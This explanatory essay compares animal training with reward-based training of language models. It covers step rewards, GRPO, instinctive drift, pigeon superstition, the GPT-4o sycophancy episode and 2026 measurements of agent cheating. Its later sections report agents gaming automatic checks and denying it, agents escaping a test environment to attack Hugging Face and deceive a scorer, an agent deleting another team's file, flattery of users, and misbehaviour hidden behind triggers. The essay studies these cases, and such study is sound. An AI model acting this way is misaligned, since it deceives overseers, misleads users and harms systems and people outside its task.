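Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage of step labels to credit assignment. If a ten-step solution goes wrong in the seventh step, labeling the whole solution "wrong" does not show the reward model where the mistake is, while step labels show that the first six steps were sound and the seventh was not. This matters most on hard problems, where nearly every solution contains an error and another "wrong" adds little information. An earlier study by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues found no difference in final performance between the two kinds of labels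 on primary school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues think that study used too few step labels to show one.

Like a click, a label on a step shows which act is being judged. But in this experiment the process model only chose among finished solutions, and the model that wrote them didn't learn from its scores. The results are therefore strong evidence that step labels help train a model to judge solutions better, but only indirect evidence that they would help a model learn to write better ones.

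### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards

In *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek trained one small model with a reward for each step and another with a reward for the whole answer. The model trained on step rewards did better on two sets of mathematics problems. Both kinds of reward came from learned models, so both could be wrong.

A year later the company had changed its mind. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the R1 project from the first version of its report, in January 2025, lists process reward models among the failed attempts. DeepSeek gave three reasons:

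- It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Models may not label steps well enough, and people can't label enough of them.
- A learned judge of steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing and complicates the whole process.

The first two reasons would be familiar to a dog trainer, who also has to decide where one act ends and the next begins. The third depends on what the learned judge is compared with. By then DeepSeek was rewarding reasoning with rules that check the final answer, which are much harder to fool.

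*DeepSeek-R1* adds that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs. In large-scale training, their benefits were small compared with the extra computing they required. The report cautions that its failures don't prove the method can't work. It gives no figures for the failed attempt, so outsiders can't tell how close the attempt came to working.

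### Step feedback after R1

Researchers have since tried to address each of these objections. To avoid the cost of human labels, in several projects they estimate a step's quality from how often continuations from that step reach the right answer. Suppose a model continues a solution eight times from the end of step six and gets the right answer six times, but from the end of step seven it succeeds only once in eight attempts. The drop in the estimate from 0.75 to 0.125 suggests that step seven contains the mistake.

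*LeanPRM* (2026) traces how the source of such labels moved from human annotators to sampled continuations to formal proof checkers. It uses labels from a proof checker to train a judge that reads ordinary mathematical prose. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a model can learn to game any learned judge of steps, which brings back a weakness that automatic checks had removed. It replaces the judge with fixed checks on the form of each step's input and output. These checks need no labels, but they don't test whether a well-formed step was a good idea.

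Both approaches need steps with a definite right and wrong. *PRO-Step* (2026) observes that, for this reason, research on process reward models remains concentrated on formal reasoning, and tries to extend it to models that look things up as they work. For these models, the judge must also decide whether the retrieved text supports each step. *FaithMed* (2026) takes a similar approach to medical questions, scoring each step by rubrics and rewarding it for scoring higher than other steps taken in a similar situation with similar evidence.

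Rewards for single steps can also bring back the positive circuit. The process reward formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds up the estimated chance of success after every step. Without discounting, a solution with five steps at 0.9 each earns 4.5, and padding the same argument to ten such steps earns 9. Lightman's scores have the opposite bias because they multiply the step probabilities, so every uncertain step lowers the score. Five steps at 0.9 give 0.59, and ten give 0.35. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step feedback can produce overly long reasoning unless something limits the reasoning as a whole.

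Rewarding each step for the change in the estimated chance of success, as in potential-based shaping, would keep a model from gaining reward by padding its answer with empty steps. If the estimate goes from 0.5 to 0.75, stays there for three empty steps and ends at 1, the rewards are 0.25, three zeros and 0.25. As a different safeguard, *DeepSeekMath* subtracts from each step's score the average score of all the steps in all the answers to the same question, so a constant added to every step's score cancels even if the answers differ in length.

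The objection about reward hacking has led several groups to give priority to the check on the final outcome. *VeriGate* (2026) aims to add step scores while keeping the reliability of an outcome check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes two other approaches. PRIME derives its step rewards from outcome labels and keeps updating its reward model on the learner's new attempts. Posterior GRPO, a method for writing code, gives extra reward for good reasoning only if the finished program is correct.

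DeepSeek-R1-Zero remains the strongest case against step rewards, because it shows how far a model can get without them. They are easiest to justify where a step can be checked by itself, or where an attempt is impractical to repeat thousands of times. The 2026 work hasn't overturned either point. For V4, DeepSeek used another source of detailed feedback. It trained a separate specialist model for each field, then combined them by on-policy distillation. In this method, a new model writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities the specialists assign to each token. That gives feedback at every token without anyone having to define a step, but it needs specialists that can already do the task.

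### Answers measured against one another

The method that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem, as described in the section on shaping. With a group of G answers that score r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average of r₁ … r_G) ÷ standard deviation of r₁ … r_G

Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Suppose the model writes four answers, and a check gives each one a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong. If only one is right, the average is 0.25, so before scaling, the right answer's advantage is 0.75 and each wrong answer's is −0.25.

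| Right answers out of four | Right answer, before scaling | Wrong answer, before scaling | Right answer, scaled | Wrong answer, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

(When all four scores are equal, the standard deviation is 0. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) mentions the usual remedy, a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.)

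The reward for a right answer thus shrinks as the model learns the skill, although the check gives the same 1 every time. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a rare success count for more. If one answer in sixteen is right, its scaled advantage is 3.87, compared with 0.26 for each right answer when fifteen are right. Many animal trainers would similarly give a handful of treats for the first good attempt and little praise for the hundredth. The method also needs more answers per question than others do. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, explains that this is because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same question.

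If a generous judge adds 1 to every score, the average also rises by 1 and the advantages stay the same. Doubling every score doesn't change the advantages either, once they are scaled.

Fading reward affects the model less than it affects a dog. An advantage of 0 doesn't push the model toward or away from a response, whereas a dog may gradually stop sitting when it is no longer rewarded, which is called extinction.

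If the scores are graded, the standard also rises as the model improves. In a group of answers scoring 6, 7, 8 and 9, the average is 7.5, so the 8 is 0.5 above average and becomes more likely. If a later group scores 8, 9, 9 and 10, the 8 is 1 below average and becomes less likely. This resembles the percentile schedule for animals, which sets the criterion by the learner's own recent responses. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, the standard stops rising when every answer is right.

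COACH also treats feedback as an advantage, but its human trainer makes the judgement relative by noticing what is normal for the robot and praising improvements. In GRPO, the check applies the same standard throughout training, and subtracting the group's average score makes the result relative. The reward for a given behaviour would therefore fade as the learner improved, even if the judge took no account of its progress.

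This feature seems to have arisen independently in COACH and GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* does not cite COACH, TAMER or any work on animal training. It presents GRPO as a way to save memory and computing by replacing PPO's value model, which serves as the critic, with a group's average score. It also notes that relative scores suit reward models, which usually learn from comparisons. Both methods do draw on actor-critic reinforcement learning, where the advantage was already a standard quantity. MacGlashan and colleagues put a person in the critic's place in COACH because people's feedback resembled an advantage.

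## Rewarded behaviour that the trainer did not intend

GRPO compares answers with one another, but the comparison depends on how accurately the answers are checked. If the check accepts solutions that only look right, training makes such solutions more common. Animal trainers have a similar problem when treats teach a dog something the trainer did not intend.

Unintended behaviour can arise because the trainer rewarded the wrong act or because a reward followed an act by accident. It can also arise when the trainer rewards the right act but the learner's older habits take over. It helps to ask how the unwanted act affects the learner's reward.

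| What went wrong | Effect of the unwanted act on the reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the wrong act | Raises it | The bicycle that earned points by circling |
| Reward by accident | Makes no difference | A pigeon that turns in circles before food that was coming anyway |
| Old habits overrun the training | Lowers it | A pig that plays with a coin it should be carrying |

A better reward would have fixed the problems with the bicycle and positive circuits, but not the pig's behaviour, because the pig's reward already depended on the right act.

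### The raccoon and the pig

In 1951 the Brelands reported that laboratory methods worked on a commercial scale. Ten years later, after training more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, they described a series of failures in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961).

One display called for a raccoon to put coins in a metal box. The raccoon easily learned to pick up a coin but had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it and getting its food. When the Brelands required two coins per reward, the raccoon rubbed them together, sometimes for minutes. The rubbing got worse even though it brought no food, so the Brelands gave up on the display.

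A pig had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward. At first it ran back and forth eagerly. Over the following weeks it began to drop the coins on the way, push them along with its snout and toss them in the air. Eventually it took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and no longer earned enough food in a day. The Brelands suspected that it wasn't hungry enough, but making it hungrier didn't help, and pig after pig developed the same problem.

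Both animals treated the coins much as their species treats food. Pigs root for food, and raccoons rub it, which may help them remove the shell of a crayfish. The Brelands called this instinctive drift. When an animal has strong instinctive behaviours similar to the one it has learned, it gradually shifts towards them, even if this delays or prevents the reward.

An animal's surroundings could determine whether an instinct appeared. In a miniature baseball game, a caged chicken pulled a loop to swing a bat, and got food if the ball reached the back fence. When the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, well-trained chickens jumped onto the field and chased the ball, which they had never been able to reach before, so the Brelands had to put the cage back.

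These anecdotes come from a business, and the paper doesn't say how many pigs the couple trained. But a laboratory result supports the main claim. *The "Superstition" Experiment* (Staddon and Simmelhag, 1971) describes how hungry pigeons start to peck a disc if it regularly lights up a few seconds before food, although they don't need to peck it to get the food. In 1969, Williams and Williams arranged for a peck to turn off the light and cancel the food, and the pigeons still kept pecking.

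The coin and the lighted disc both came before food, as a click does. An animal can root a coin or peck a disc but can't handle a click, so a sound might be a safer signal, though these studies didn't test the idea.

The paper pleased many biologists and psychologists. In remarks reproduced by Cattle Dog Publishing, Marian Breland Bailey recalled that some behaviour analysts thought the couple were abandoning their field. Skinner thought so too at first, but he and the couple later made up.

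### Pigeons and a feeder on a timer

The Brelands were less sure about the cause in another chicken act, in which the bird only had to stand on a platform for about 15 seconds. More than half of the birds they tried scratched vigorously at the floor while they waited, and the Brelands turned this into a "dancing chicken" exhibit. They thought the scratching was instinctive, but conceded that accidental reward might explain it.

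Skinner had proposed that explanation for pigeons in 1948. For *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, he put hungry birds in a cage where a timer presented food at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever they did. Six of the eight developed a clear habit. One turned anticlockwise two or three times between meals, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads from side to side.

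Skinner reasoned that if a bird happens to be doing something when food arrives, it will do it more often. The bird is then more likely to be doing the same thing at the next delivery, which strengthens the habit again. He compared the result to people's rituals for changing their luck at cards. After the food stopped, one bird that hopped from side to side made more than 10,000 hops before it had almost quit.

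If chance determines which act the food strengthens, different birds should develop different habits, and the act that food follows most often should grow stronger. Staddon and Simmelhag repeated the experiment and recorded what the pigeons did in each second between meals. Four birds received food regardless of their behaviour, every 12 seconds in one part of the experiment and at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds in another.

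Just after a meal, the birds turned, flapped their wings or paced along the wall. These activities varied from bird to bird, but food rarely followed them directly, so accidental reward is a poor explanation for them. As the next meal approached, all four birds eventually behaved in much the same way, pecking the wall near the feeder.

It is even harder to explain how this pecking began using Skinner's account. In the early sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the feeder opening, and food followed this behaviour more often than any other. By Skinner's account it should have become stronger, but it disappeared abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird did not peck at all in its first seven sessions, then switched to pecking in the eighth.

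Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that the passage of time had become a signal for food, and that pigeons respond to such a signal by pecking because they peck at food. They admitted that this did not explain every case. Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, found that most of their pigeons hardly pecked at all. The birds bobbed their heads, stepped from side to side and bumped against the feeder wall, all in strikingly similar ways.

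Timberlake and Lucas also tried to produce a superstition on purpose. They trained two birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, then fed all four on a timer, whatever the birds did. The training did not make pecking or turning more common in the behaviour that developed later, although accidental rewards should have kept these acts going. When the researchers put the feeder in the middle of the floor, most birds circled, much as pigeons do when they search the ground for food.

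The two teams disagree about pecking, but both sets of results suggest that most of the behaviour came from the pigeons' natural ways of getting food. Skinner stood by his observation, writing in *Upon Further Reflection* that a pigeon fed every twenty seconds soon shows "a food-getting ritual of unpredictable topography". The later recordings are evidence mainly against his claim that the ritual is unpredictable. They don't rule out accidental learning altogether, and the detection dog that lifted a paw while it waited for its ball may be a real example of it.

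The pigeons also show a limit of the test in the table. Their rituals made no difference to how much they ate. One would expect this from accidental reward, but also from a harmless old habit. Researchers had to compare birds with one another to tell the two explanations apart.

A learning program can also be rewarded by accident. Suppose a broken check marks answers right or wrong at random, and a model trained with GRPO writes four answers to each question. The four marks will be mixed 87.5% of the time, and training will then favour the answers that happened to be marked right. Over thousands of questions the luck should mostly even out, because no kind of answer is marked right more often than another. A dog that gets twenty treats in a lesson has far fewer chances to learn that the paw didn't matter.

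### Users who rewarded flattery

A reward for the wrong act favours the same behaviour every time, so the error does not even out. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

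During training, OpenAI combines several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a new signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

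A modest change in how reward signals are weighted can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once ratings make up more than about 44% of the total. Below that point, a designer could increase the weight of ratings several times and the honest answer would still score higher.

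OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The new model did well on standard tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good trial results, a decision it later called wrong.

The trial was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped to train the model. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in a trial too. The expert testers were more useful because they judged the model by something other than those ratings.

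A dog trainer who rewards a sit is not personally affected by how the dog sits, but ChatGPT's users were rating answers about their own ideas and feelings, so a model could earn approval by changing how they felt about themselves. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

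OpenAI's account is good evidence that user ratings can favour flattery, but it doesn't show how much of this change the ratings caused. OpenAI altered several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. To isolate the effect of the ratings, it would need to train the same model with and without them.

### How often agents cheat in 2026

Automatic checks don't enjoy flattery, but a model can satisfy them without doing the work. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, launched a public record of such behaviour in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each model's rate of reward hacking, the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports further results:

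| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences between models could be due to chance, since the plausible range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be due to chance. Models from the same developer also differ widely, so cheating doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of training by reward.

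Gray Swan includes behaviour other than tampering with a score. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams and deleted a large file that another team was still using. This may have been carelessness, and the deletion alone doesn't show whether earlier rewards taught the agent to behave that way.

The UK's AI Security Institute found a narrower range in tests of hacking skill. According to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), the institute counted an attempt to cheat whenever a model broke the rules or went outside the task. GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five models, at 7.8%. The institute thinks the rate depends largely on how developers train a model, not only on its ability. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) adds that most of the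 models would not admit to cheating when asked.

Cheating can also do damage outside a test. Faisal describes how OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

It is much harder to say how often ordinary users encounter such behaviour. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, and a language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints or knows how many tasks went well, so these numbers can't be turned into a rate.

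### What else a model learns from cheating

A dog that gets cheese for stealing from one table may try other tables. Similarly, Faisal reports that in research Anthropic published in August 2026, models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. The reward had apparently taught them something broader than how to cheat on one task.

One possible remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the developer asks for the unwanted behaviour during training in the hope that the model won't show it when nobody asks. If the instructions permit a shortcut, a model that takes it is following instructions, so rewarding it is less likely to teach the model to break rules.

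Dog trainers teach a dog to bark on command by feeding it only for barks that follow the word "speak". The dog may then bark less without the command, but it hasn't forgotten how. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can similarly hide a language model's misbehaviour behind triggers in the context. A model might then pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a prompt contains the trigger.

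The comparison also suggests a weakness in the method. The dog learns partly from barks that go unrewarded, but a model that sees the request in every training example never gets that contrast. It has to infer that the behaviour is unwelcome without the request.

Agents can also pick up cheating without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. When agents moved to a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work.

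Acceptance can't be the whole explanation, because most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". An animal trainer would expect an act to become less attractive after it visibly fails. Language models, however, learn by predicting how text continues, and they may have copied the rejected cheat because they tend to continue in the manner of whatever they have just read.

### Whether language models drift

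If that explanation is right, a habit learned from text can override a clear signal about what works, much as the pig's instinct to root overrode its training. But most of the machine failures described here are not instinctive drift, because they were rewarded. The pig lost food by rooting, while ChatGPT's flattery earned approval and a cheat that fools a check earns the same reward as honest work.

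A language model gets its first habits from the text it learns to predict, not from evolution, and it has them before anyone rewards its answers. Later training adjusts the same numbers inside the model that produce those habits. If an old habit appears during that training and is rewarded less than the alternative, the training should weaken it, whereas nothing the Brelands did with food weakened the pig's urge to root.

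Developers often preserve old habits on purpose. Many add a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour, partly to limit reward hacking. In the standard form of this penalty, the best the model can do is to choose between two answers with odds of

new odds = old odds × e^(difference in reward ÷ β)

where β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model used to prefer a habitual answer by 99 to 1, and the better answer earns 1 more. With β at 0.5, the habitual answer is still ahead by about 13 to 1, so the model gives it 93% of the time. With β at 0.1, it gives it less than 0.5% of the time.

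This pull towards old behaviour differs from instinctive drift because the designer chooses its strength, and it doesn't grow stronger once the model has learned the better answer. The pig carried its coins well for weeks before it got worse. A language model would show the same drift if it mastered a task and then slid back towards habits from the text it was first trained on, even though the reward was correct and unchanged.

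A researcher could look for this by taking models that had first learned from different kinds of text and testing saved copies of each from different points in a long training run. The test would be whether each model drifted back towards patterns in the text it had first learned from, as the raccoon went back to washing and the pig to rooting. A fall in performance alone would not be enough, since training can go wrong in many ways. Gray Swan's rates can't be used to test this because they don't follow a model through its training, and neither can Vaid's results, because those agents changed their behaviour without being trained.

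The Brelands' baseball chickens may be a closer match for language models than the pig. The cage stopped the chickens from chasing the ball, so they never learned that chasing it earned nothing. Training by reward can likewise correct only the habits that show up during training. A model that has always worked in a restricted environment may have old habits that reward never corrected, and they could appear the first time someone removes the restrictions.
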